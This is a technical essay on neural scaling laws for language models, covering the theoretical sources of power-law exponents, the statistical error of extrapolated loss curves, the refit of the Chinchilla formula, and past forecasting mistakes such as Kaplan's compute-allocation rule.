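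Bahri and colleagues also describe variance-limited scaling. If a model stays the same size while its dataset size D grows, its loss approaches a limit. The remaining gap comes from the random choice of training examples, whose variance is proportional to 1/D. If the loss depends smoothly on that choice, the gap also shrinks as 1/D, so the exponent is −1 for any kind of data. The loss of very wide networks also approaches a limit as width grows, with a gap proportional to 1/width.

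*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that both kinds of scaling occur together. The loss scales with the scarcer resource at the resolution-limited exponent and with the more plentiful one at the variance-limited exponent. If a developer increases only the data, the slow, resolution-limited line therefore ends when model size becomes the bottleneck, and the loss approaches a plateau.

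The line can also end because the data have no finer detail left. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed a simplified learning system whose data combine a finite number of hidden patterns, with strengths that fall as a power law. The loss follows a power law only while the training set and the model are both much smaller than the number of patterns. Beyond that, performance plateaus. A straight line can't rule out a special scale of this kind, and Maloney and colleagues do not know how many patterns natural text or images contain.

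A more recent theory calculates the data exponent from measurements of the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that more data let a model use words from further back. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), while the random noise in an estimate from D tokens falls as D^(−1/2). Correlations stand out from the noise up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its limit as n^(−γ). Putting the distance into this expression gives

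L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is −0.185. The predicted exponent for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is −0.141. Both predictions agreed with the learning curves of newly trained models over most of the measured range, and Cagnetta and colleagues adjusted no constants to make them fit. This agreement is stronger evidence than a good fit to a curve someone has already seen.

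The tested models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. The line should end once models can use all the text they can read at once, but it may bend earlier. In WikiText-103, the correlations between tokens follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the exponent for shorter distances. If their theory is right, the slope of the loss curve should change once models have enough data to use the longer-distance correlations.

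### Power laws from random graphs

Most of these explanations trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They made a random graph with 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, so each point had about 13 neighbours on average. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point in a random walk along the links, where each step was equally likely to go to any neighbour.

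Neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the steps followed a power law, and the correlations along the walk decayed exponentially. The loss still fell as a power law plus a floor, which again fitted much better than an exponential. The average exponents were −1.03 for parameters and −0.75 for data.

They then used training data progressively closer to natural language. In the table, bigram text is text in which each token depends only on the previous one, with probabilities taken from real web pages.

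| Training data | Exponent α for parameters | Exponent α for data |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural language | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The random-graph result shows that loss can follow a power law without power-law data. But the exponents changed considerably with the training data, so the data still matter. The power law for natural language may also have a different source from the one for random walks. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, for example, could be correct for text even though it does not apply to walks whose correlations decay exponentially.

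Sampling noise explains part of the result. A program that learned the graph by counting steps would have no other source of error, so its excess loss would be proportional to 1/D, as in variance-limited scaling. That power law needs no special structure in the data. But the transformer's loss fell more slowly, with an exponent of −0.75 instead of −1, and counting does not explain the difference.

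Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that power laws might develop inside the network during training even if the data have none. They add that the line for parameters might depend on how well people train small models, which often fail because training does not find a good solution even when one exists. Perfect training at every size might remove the power law. Their random-graph results depended on careful tuning, but the results for natural language seemed less sensitive to it.

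### Power laws from the network itself

The power law might come from the network rather than the data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. A model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, so their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition.

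The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in m dimensions they average 1/m. The squared overlap of two such vectors pointing in random directions is therefore also 1/m on average. If the loss comes from this interference, it should be inversely proportional to the width m.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea with a small network that compressed 10,240 features into as few as 8 numbers and then reconstructed them. With strong superposition, the exponents were between −0.89 and −1.01, whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. With weak superposition, the network left out the rarer features, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, much as in the quantization model.

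Four families of real language models gave a width exponent of −0.91. But the measured overlaps come from the models' output layers, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they do not show what determines the loss in the rest of the network.

This theory gives the most definite end. Among v vectors in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap must be at least

(v − m) / (m·(v − 1))

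This is close to 1/m when v is much larger than m, and zero when m = v, because every vector can then have its own direction. The limit falls below 1/m gradually, by about 10% when the width is a tenth of the vocabulary size and by 50% when it is half. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that the researchers expect the power law to end when the width equals the vocabulary size.

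That end is still far away for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) estimates that the best width, m, is about 64 times the number of layers, and that a model has about 12·m²·(layers) parameters. A model as wide as its vocabulary would then have about 24 trillion parameters. The end could be further still, because models also represent ideas that do not correspond to single tokens. Reaching it would remove only the error caused by overlap.

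Liu and Gore combine superposition with two other mechanisms. In one, errors from different layers partly average out, which gives a loss proportional to 1/depth. The other involves softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. As the network assigns more probability to the right token, the signal for further learning weakens, and the loss falls in proportion to training time to the power −1/3. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found the same exponent in small models whenever one softmax layer had to produce sharply peaked probabilities.

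When width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters grows as m³, so both of those errors fall as N^(−1/3). In single-pass training, the amount of data is roughly proportional to training time, which gives an error term of D^(−1/3). The formula for the frontier, αβ/(α + β), gives an exponent of −1/6 for compute. Liu and Gore think these exponents are the same for all current language models, and that data and network design change only the constants in front.

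### What the theories add to a forecast

Several quite different theories predict exponents close to the measured ones. The refit of Hoffmann's data in the table is by Barkeshli and colleagues.

| Theory | Quantity | Predicted α | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Data, given 0.34 for parameters | 0.25 | 0.28 (Hoffmann), 0.37 (refit) |
| Liu and colleagues | Width | 1 | 0.91 |
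| Liu and Gore | Data | 0.33 | 0.28 (Hoffmann), 0.37 (refit) |
| Liu and Gore | Compute frontier | 0.167 | 0.154 (Hoffmann), 0.178 (refit) |

The two fits to Hoffmann's data differ from each other more than Liu and Gore's prediction differs from either, so a match of this quality can't show which mechanism is responsible.

The choice of theory may not matter much when a forecast extends compute by only a few factors of ten. Starting from the same point, exponents of −0.154 and −0.167 give reducible losses that differ by about 13% after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Hoffmann's formula gives a reducible loss of 0.23 nats at 10,000 PF-days, so the difference there is about 0.03 nats. A forecaster would usually gain more from measuring the floor and the slope more accurately.

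The theories differ more on where the line bends or ends. Depending on the mechanism, it does so when the model runs out of skills to learn, finer detail in the data, usable context or room for interference. Developers can read only the context and interference limits directly from a model's design, and they can move them by choosing a longer context or a larger vocabulary. No one has measured how many skills or hidden patterns natural text contains.

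Liu and Gore suggest a way to reconcile the theories, and it would make the line bend. The data might set the exponent early in training, in the range of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues calculated, and softmax might raise it to about 1/3 once the model's predictions become sharply peaked. A line fitted only to the early stage would then underestimate how quickly the reducible loss falls later.

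Training the same large networks on texts with different correlations could distinguish between these views. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues implies that the slopes would differ, while Liu and Gore expect parallel lines at different heights. Slopes in the random-graph study varied with the data, which supports a role for the data, but its networks had only two layers and may have been too small for Liu and Gore's exponents to apply. If large networks gave parallel lines, developers could reuse an exponent from one dataset on another and would need only a few small runs to find the new constant. Otherwise, they would need to train a series of models of different sizes for every new mixture of text.

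## How large is the error of an extrapolated line?

Even if a loss curve is exactly straight, forecasters have to estimate its slope from a few runs whose losses scatter slightly. If the curve is a power law, a standard statistical formula gives the size of the resulting forecast error.

### The prediction interval

Write u for log x, the horizontal position of a run on the log-log plot. Suppose we fit a line to n runs by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances. If the runs scatter independently and equally around the true line, the variance of the forecast error at a new position u* is

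s²·[1 + 1/n + (u* − ū)² / Σ(uᵢ − ū)²]

Here ū is the average position of the fitted runs, and s is the typical scatter of log y around the line. The 1 accounts for the scatter of the new run, 1/n for uncertainty in the height of the line, and the remaining fraction for uncertainty in its slope. Only the slope term depends on how far the forecast extends.

Five runs at decades 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have an average position of 2, and their squared distances from that average add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The bracket is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 at the centre and 1 + 0.2 + 36/10 = 4.8 at decade 8. The variance is four times as large at decade 8 as at the centre, and the standard error is twice as large, even though the form of the curve is right.

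| Position of the forecast | Bracket | Standard error | 95% prediction interval if s is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade 2 (centre) | 1.2 | 1.10 s | ±3.5% |
| Decade 4 (largest run) | 1.6 | 1.26 s | ±4.0% |
| Decade 6 | 2.8 | 1.67 s | ±5.3% |
| Decade 8 | 4.8 | 2.19 s | ±7.0% |
| Decade 12 | 11.2 | 3.35 s | ±10.7% |

The intervals are wide partly because five runs give a poor estimate of the scatter, s, so a 95% interval has to extend 3.18 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. If we knew from other experiments that the scatter was 1%, the interval at decade 8 would shrink to ±4.3%.

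*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that the forecast is also a weighted sum of the measured values. For a forecast at decade 8, the weights of the five runs, from smallest to largest, are −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. If the loss of the largest run is 1% too high, the forecast is 1.4% too high. If the loss of the smallest run is 1% too high, the line becomes too steep and the forecast is 1% too low. The same error in the middle run raises the forecast by only 0.2%.

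Training five models at each of the five sizes would lower the standard error at decade 8 from 2.19 s to 1.33 s. Keeping five runs but placing two at the smallest size, two at the largest and one in the middle would lower it to 1.86 s, but a bend would be harder to notice with only three sizes.

The formula assumes that the fitted curve has the right form. For the straight line fitted to the invented example with a floor of 2, the 95% prediction interval at x = 10⁶ runs from 0.40 to 1.76, but the true loss is 2.16. The interval excludes the true loss because the formula treats the U-shaped residuals as random scatter.

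### Reading the line from loss to compute

A developer can use the line to predict the loss for a given compute budget, or to find the compute needed for a given loss. When the line is shallow, the same error in slope causes a much larger error in the compute estimate than in the loss estimate.

Suppose a fitted exponent of 0.050 is off by 0.005. The fitted and true lines are 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 decades apart vertically at four decades from where they cross, so the predicted loss is off by a factor of 10^0.02, or about 5%. Changing the loss by that much along a line with exponent 0.05 takes a change in compute of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 decades, a factor of 2.5. A training run budgeted at $10 million might need $25 million to reach its target.

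The horizontal error equals the vertical error divided by α, with both measured in decades, so an exponent of 0.05 makes the horizontal error 20 times the vertical one. In the five-run example with 1% scatter, the ±7% interval for the loss at decade 8 corresponds to a factor of about four in compute in either direction.

Zhao and Ren note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) that the line also gives the increase in compute needed to halve the reducible loss. With no floor, that increase is roughly a million-fold at α = 0.050, 4.9 million-fold at 0.045, and 300,000-fold at 0.055, so an uncertainty of ±0.005 in α produces a 16-fold range in the compute needed.

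When the loss has a floor, the curve flattens as compute grows, so the same percentage error in loss corresponds to a larger percentage error in compute. On the frontier of Hoffmann's formula, a 1% error in loss corresponds to an error in compute of about 20% at 1 PF-day and about 70% at 10,000 PF-days.

### The floor and the exponent trade off

Forecasters usually have to estimate the floor from the same runs as the exponent. A higher floor with a steeper exponent can fit those runs nearly as well, because subtracting more from every loss leaves smaller remainders, which fall by a larger proportion over the same range.

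Suppose the true curve is L = 1.7 + 2·x^(−0.15) and the runs cover x = 1 to x = 100. All three curves in the table match the true loss at both ends, 3.70 at x = 1 and 2.70 at x = 100.

| Floor | Exponent α | Loss at x = 10 | Loss at x = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.131 | 3.13 | 1.86 |
| 1.7 (true) | 0.150 | 3.12 | 1.95 |
| 1.9 | 0.175 | 3.10 | 2.06 |

In the middle of the data, both wrong curves are within 0.5% of the true one, which is less than the variation Kaplan and colleagues estimated between training runs. Four orders of magnitude beyond the data, their forecasts differ by about 10%. The estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ even more. If the floor is 1.5, reaching a loss of 1.86 takes x = 10⁶, but if the floor is 1.9, no amount of compute can reach it.

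*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows the same trade-off. It adds the same constant to every model's parameter count in the Hoffmann data and refits the formula, using constants from about −40 million to +40 million. The smallest model has 42 million parameters. As the constant rises, the fitted exponent for parameters rises from 0.199 to 0.481 and the floor from 1.565 to 1.897.

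Adding a constant to every count changes the small models' counts proportionally more than the large ones', which bends the curve, and the fit compensates by changing both numbers. Multiplying all the counts by a constant changed almost nothing except the coefficient A, as expected for a change of units. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the published counts are ambiguous by up to 15.2%, depending on how one calculates them from the models' dimensions. This made little difference to the fit because the discrepancy is broadly similar across sizes.

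### Fitting logarithms or raw values

The line also depends on which errors the fit minimises. Least squares on logarithms penalises percentage errors, while least squares on raw values penalises absolute errors. A 1% miss is 0.06 nats at a loss of 6 and 0.02 nats at a loss of 2, so after squaring, a raw fit gives the first miss nine times the weight of the second. Small models have the higher losses, so a raw fit follows them more closely than a logarithmic fit does.

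The effect reverses if we subtract a floor from the loss before taking logarithms. An error of 0.02 nats is 2% of a reducible loss of 1, but 20% of a reducible loss of 0.1. The largest models have the smallest reducible losses, so their noise can dominate the fit. Li and colleagues warn that taking logarithms exaggerates errors at small values. They generally advise against it, though they found the practice very common.

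Whether to fit the logarithms of the losses or their raw values depends on the noise. Logarithms give each run the right weight if runs vary by a fixed percentage, and raw values do if runs vary by a fixed number of nats. Many researchers handle outliers with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so one bad run can't pull the curve far.

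Taking logarithms also doesn't make every scaling law linear. If L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, log L does not split into separate terms for N and D. Fitting log L as a weighted sum of log N and log D fits a different formula, a product of two power laws without the floor E.

Converting a forecast back from logarithms introduces a further bias. If ln y is normally distributed around its forecast with standard deviation σ, exponentiating the forecast gives the median of y. The mean is higher by a factor of e^(σ²/2), because an upward error in ln y changes y by more than a downward error of the same size.

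For loss forecasts, the bias is only 0.1% when σ is 5%. For compute estimates, it can be large. If one standard error is a factor of 2.5, then σ is ln 2.5, or 0.92, and the mean is about 52% above the median. A developer who budgets using the line's estimate would overspend about half the time, and the overruns would be larger on average than the savings.

### Refitting the Hoffmann formula

The best-known dispute over fitting errors concerns the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Hoffmann's team had not released its data, so *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered it from a figure. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to a precision of about 0.01. Besiroglu's team recovered 245 runs and left out five with unusually high losses, whose models had all been trained on very little data for their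 size.

They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from the data, with repeats allowed, refitted the formula, and did this thousands of times. The spread of the fitted constants shows how much they depend on which runs are in the data.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
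| Coefficient A (parameters) | 406.4 | 482 | 125 |
| Exponent α (parameters) | 0.34 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| Coefficient B (data) | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| Exponent β (data) | 0.28 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The standard error of B is 62% of its value, but most of that error has little effect on forecasts near the data. B is the height of the data term at D = 1, a dataset of one token, about ten decades away from any real run. Raising β by 0.02 lowers the data term at 10¹¹ tokens by a factor of 1.66, and raising B by 66% cancels that change exactly. The fitted values of B and β therefore rise and fall together, and these forecasts depend mainly on their combination.

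Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the narrower interval would have required about 2,500 times as many training runs, or some 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably made fewer than 500.

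Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the poor fit, and Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the more serious one. Hoffmann's team had minimised the average error over the runs instead of the sum, which made their optimisation program stop before it reached the best fit. The program also stopped early in every bootstrap sample, when the constants had barely moved from their starting values, so all the refits gave similar constants and the interval looked narrow.

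The other cause was rounding. The unrounded data exponent was 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large at 10¹¹ tokens. Correcting the rounding closed most of the visible gap, but the refit was still clearly better.

The corrected formula also removed a contradiction. The original constants imply that a model with Chinchilla's compute should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, and the paper's other two methods supported that ratio. The refit also gives about 20.

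The refit changes the predicted loss at a given amount of compute much less than it changes the compute needed to reach a given loss. At 10,000 PF-days, the printed formula's frontier gives a loss of 1.92 nats and the refit's gives 1.96, about 2.5% higher. But reaching a loss of 1.92 takes about 9,000 PF-days according to the printed formula and about 72,000 according to the refit, eight times as much. The refit has a higher floor and steeper exponents, so its frontier is lower than the printed formula's at 1 PF-day and higher at 10,000.

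### Errors across many model families

To find out how large forecast errors usually are, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) collected the training records of 485 published models from more than 40 families, each a set of models that differ only in size and amount of training data. It fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, mostly by leaving out a family's largest model and predicting its loss from the others.

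The best error they typically obtained was about 4%. They regard this as close to the practical limit, because retraining the same model from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. That is much more than the 0.7% implied by Kaplan and colleagues' estimate. With 3.5% scatter, the slope in the five-run example above would have a standard error of about 0.005, the size of error that shifted compute by a factor of 2.5.

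A forecast with a 4% error is still useful for comparing designs. Choshen and colleagues found no widely adopted change to language models that had been motivated by a difference of less than 4%. When they used the best loss among the smaller models as the forecast, without extrapolating, the average error was 18%.

Some forecasts had large errors. In one test, researchers took the constants for model size from another study and fitted the rest using a single smaller model. For OPT, a family of models from Meta, forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when based on a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25% with 13 billion and 15% with 30 billion. For OLMo, another family, the same method's forecast for a 7-billion-parameter model, based on a 1-billion-parameter one, was off by less than 1%.

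Training more models often improved the forecast more than training larger ones. Adding a large model to the fit sometimes made the forecast worse, because models at the end of the range strongly affect the fitted line and that model happened to have an unusually high or low loss. Choshen and colleagues recommend using at least five models of different sizes. They also advise including losses recorded during training, except those from the first 10 billion tokens. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, leaving out those early losses cut the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

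Three combinations of the five fitted constants accounted for 99.5% of the variation between families, so the constants did not vary independently. The coefficient A rose with the exponent α, and B rose with β, as expected from the cancellation in the Hoffmann refit. An unusual coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a family scales differently.

Many published laws were fitted to less data than these. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that most of those that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50 per law, and some used as few as four. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), which used 47 experiments, acknowledges that wide intervals may be a valid criticism of its results.

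Readers often can't check the fits either. Only 28 of the 51 papers described their fitting method, and 19 provided analysis code. Most of the 51 did not meaningfully test their law. Li and colleagues also found no agreement on how many orders of magnitude a law can be extended and stay accurate.

They tested how much fitting choices matter by refitting the same data in different ways. A program that fits a curve with several constants starts from a guess and improves it, and it can get stuck near that guess. When they started from Hoffmann's constants on the recovered Hoffmann data, they got nearly the same constants back. They got a different law, with a lower fitting error, when they tried several thousand starting guesses and kept the best result.

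Fitting choices do not always matter this much. *ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained image-generating models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters and found that the best amount of data was about 200 image tokens per parameter. Many other fitting methods gave answers within about 17 tokens per parameter of that figure. The models were trained on up to 400 tokens per parameter, so the best ratio was well inside the data, and finding it took only interpolation, which is much easier than extending a curve.

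### Small models and hundreds of trials

Li and colleagues reported that laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable, and Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, investigated why. The problem matters because small runs take little compute, which tempts researchers to collect many of them and extrapolate further.

They fitted the usual formula, with a floor and two power-law terms, to models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions during the research and kept the 268-million size for the final test. At each size they trained many models with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), including the learning rate, the batch size and five others. They used the lowest loss for each combination of model size and training length.

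The number of configurations tried at each size mattered more than anything else.

| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | no visible scaling law |
| 16 | too noisy for a reliable fit |
| 64 | clearly visible law, weak extrapolation |
| 256 | accurate law |

Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have about a 28% chance of including such a configuration at 4 million parameters and a 73% chance at 134 million. At 4 million, sixteen tries raise the chance to 73%, and 64 raise it to more than 99%.

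Poor tuning is more harmful than ordinary scatter because it can only raise the loss, and it does so most for the smallest models. When a straight line through four equally spaced sizes is used to forecast the loss at 268 million parameters, the weights on the measured losses, from smallest model to largest, are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. If the 4-million-parameter loss is 2% too high, the forecast is 2.2% too low. Insufficient tuning of the smallest models makes the loss appear to fall faster with size than it does. The prediction interval does not include this error because it is calculated as if losses were equally likely to be too high or too low.

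Other choices had less effect on whether a law appeared. All six ways of counting parameters that Lourie and colleagues tried gave a reasonable law. Fits with quite different constants can predict losses well, so this result is compatible with the large changes in exponent that Schaeffer and colleagues produced. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of each run made the law more precise, cutting the mean squared error on the test size by 98%.

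With thorough tuning, the extrapolated line typically missed by about 0.0045 bits per character at 268 million parameters, eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. This tuning is practical because compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion to model size. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

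Longer extrapolations from the same small models were much less reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs at each of the four sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther out, because the estimated floors varied widely. Far beyond the data, each forecast nearly equals its estimated floor, and the small models' results were too far above the floor to give a reliable estimate of it.

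The choice of floor affected which of two transformer designs looked better at large sizes. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a convenient range, and designers can place them before or after the main operations of each layer. Lourie and colleagues fitted one law to each design. When they gave each law its own floor, the design with normalisation afterwards seemed to overtake the other at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they made both laws share a floor, the design with normalisation before stayed ahead.

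Lourie and colleagues preferred the now-standard design, which puts normalisation first, because it did better at the sizes they had measured and was easier to tune. They advise comparing designs at sizes close to those measured, where the fits agree, instead of comparing their predicted final losses.

### Forecast errors for technology costs

Economists and engineers have tested power-law forecasts on the costs of technologies. An experience curve plots a product's cost against the total number of units ever made. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that this curve is a power law, so each doubling of total production lowers the cost by the same percentage.

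In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law and five other formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data available at a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A formula in which cost falls exponentially over time was nearly as accurate, because production had usually grown exponentially, and a power law of an exponentially growing quantity is itself exponential in time. The square root of the error in the logarithm of cost grew roughly linearly with the length of the forecast, typically by 0.025 per year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate.

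Errors can grow this quickly because cost changes persist. If a shortage or an invention moves the cost off its trend this year, next year's cost starts from the new level. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, built their prediction intervals on this assumption and tested them on 51 products and technologies, where they worked reasonably well. If production grows at a steady rate, a forecast τ years ahead from m past yearly changes has an error variance of

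σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term is the sum of the future shocks, and the second comes from the uncertain slope. With 20 past changes, the standard error of a ten-year forecast is 3.8 times that of a one-year forecast. If the points scattered independently around a fixed line, the formula at the start of this section would make it only 1.14 times as large.

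Experience curves are steeper than loss curves, so the production needed to reach a target cost is easier to estimate than the compute needed to reach a target loss. If each doubling of production lowers the cost by 20%, the exponent is −0.32, and a 10% error in the cost forecast shifts the required production by a factor of about 1.3. On a loss curve with an exponent of −0.05, the same 10% error shifts the required compute by a factor of 6.7.

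Independent scatter is a reasonable assumption for a ladder of models trained with one recipe, because an unlucky random start in one run does not affect the next. The assumption is less reasonable for forecasts across several generations of models. Developers carry improvements in data and software from each generation to the next, so deviations from the trend accumulate, as they do for costs. An interval based on independent scatter would therefore be too narrow.

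## When have straight-line forecasts in AI gone wrong?

The error formulas above assume that the fitted curve has the right form and that every run is measured the same way. In the best-documented failures of straight-line forecasts in AI, one of these assumptions was false. Kaplan and colleagues found the first sign of trouble in their own results in 2020, when they saw that two of their lines could not both continue, even though none showed a bend.

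### Where two of Kaplan's lines cross

One of the two lines gives the loss for a compute budget C. The other gives the lowest loss that a dataset of D tokens allows, however large the model. To compare them, Kaplan and colleagues worked out how much data their compute-efficient training would use. If the model sees each token only once, the amount is about

D = 4 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.26 tokens, with C in PF-days

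Putting this into the data line turns it into a function of compute:

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 ≈ 1.98 · C^(−0.025)

The compute line in the same form is

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 ≈ 2.66 · C^(−0.050)

At 1 PF-day, the compute line predicts a loss of 2.66. This is above 1.98, the lowest loss the data would allow, so the two lines don't conflict there. But the compute line falls twice as fast and eventually drops below the data line. No model can reach a lower loss than its data allow, so at least one of the lines must fail at or before the point where they cross.

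The lines meet where C^0.0253 = 2.66/1.98, or about 1.34. Taking logarithms gives log C = 0.127/0.0253, or about 5, so they cross near 10⁵ PF-days. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token. Their estimate probably differs because they used more digits than they printed. They also warn that these values could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

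The distance from 1 PF-day to the crossing, in powers of ten, is the gap between the lines at 1 PF-day divided by the difference between their slopes. That difference is about 0.025, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the gap by 40. The printed lines are 6% apart at 10⁴ PF-days, so a 6% error in the height of either line would be enough to move the crossing from 10⁵ to 10⁴ PF-days. The table shows the effect of other small changes with everything else held fixed.

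| Change to the printed lines | Crossing (PF-days) |
|---|---|
| None | about 106,000 |
| Compute slope −0.054 instead of −0.050 | about 22,000 |
| Compute slope −0.046 | about 940,000 |
| Compute line 3% lower | about 32,000 |
| Data slope rounded to −0.03 | about 2.3 million |

Kaplan and colleagues calculated the slope of −0.054 from their separate formula for model size and training steps, so an error of this size was quite possible.

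"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that the crossing might mark the point where Transformers have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. Later models give no support for a limit at the compute level of the crossing. GPT-3's size and training data imply that its training used about 3,600 PF-days. Outside estimates put GPT-4's compute at about 70 times as much, or some 250,000 PF-days, and OpenAI reported that its loss still matched the curve fitted to smaller models.

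The lines crossed because Kaplan and colleagues' compute-efficient recipe increased data only as C^0.26. Their own results on overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new text, implied that data should grow as C^0.54. If data grow as C^0.5, the slope of the data limit becomes −0.095 × 0.5, or about −0.048. The data limit is then almost parallel to the compute line, and the crossing moves far beyond any practical budget. Developers later adopted a recipe of this kind, so nobody trained the models for which the contradiction would have mattered. The compute line still had no floor and would have had to bend eventually, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged.

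### The wrong split between model size and data

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the division of compute between model size and data as the core of the subject. Developers also made their most expensive mistake on this question, by following a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent close to 0.5. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model would be about 155 times larger under the first rule and about 32 times larger under the second.

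The larger model is trained on less data. Under Kaplan's rule, the number of training tokens per parameter falls almost threefold with each tenfold increase in compute, while under Hoffmann's it stays at about 20. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, Gopher 1.1 and Megatron-Turing NLG 0.5. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues say in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

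Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data, showed that Kaplan's older rule was wasteful. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison at 10²¹ FLOP between a model sized by Kaplan's rule and one sized by their own. The model sized by their rule had a clear advantage there too.

According to Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, a developer who divided compute optimally between model size and training data could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about 23% of the compute Gopher used. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the figure is about 44%. By either estimate, more than half of the compute in one of the largest training runs of its time was not needed to reach that loss.

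### Why small models gave the wrong slope

Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the method one step at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They estimated the best model size at each of 12 compute budgets, up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and fitted a power law to those estimates. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. The third column extends each line to the compute used for Chinchilla, about 23,000 times their largest budget.

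| Method, with corrections added in turn | Exponent for model size | Best size at Chinchilla's compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 3 trillion | 0.999 |
| Count the last layer | 0.706 | 787 billion | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 292 billion | 0.993 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion | 0.998 |
| Tune settings for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 77 billion | 0.997 |

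Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, so the last line's forecast is close to Hoffmann's answer, while the first line's is about 40 times too high. The worst forecast also has the highest R². Its 95% interval for the exponent, 0.82 to 0.85, excludes every later estimate because the interval accounts only for random scatter, and these errors were systematic.

Kaplan and colleagues based their advice on an exponent of 0.73, which includes their correction for batch size. Without the correction, they had found 0.88. When Porian and colleagues repeated the correction on their own runs, they got 0.717.

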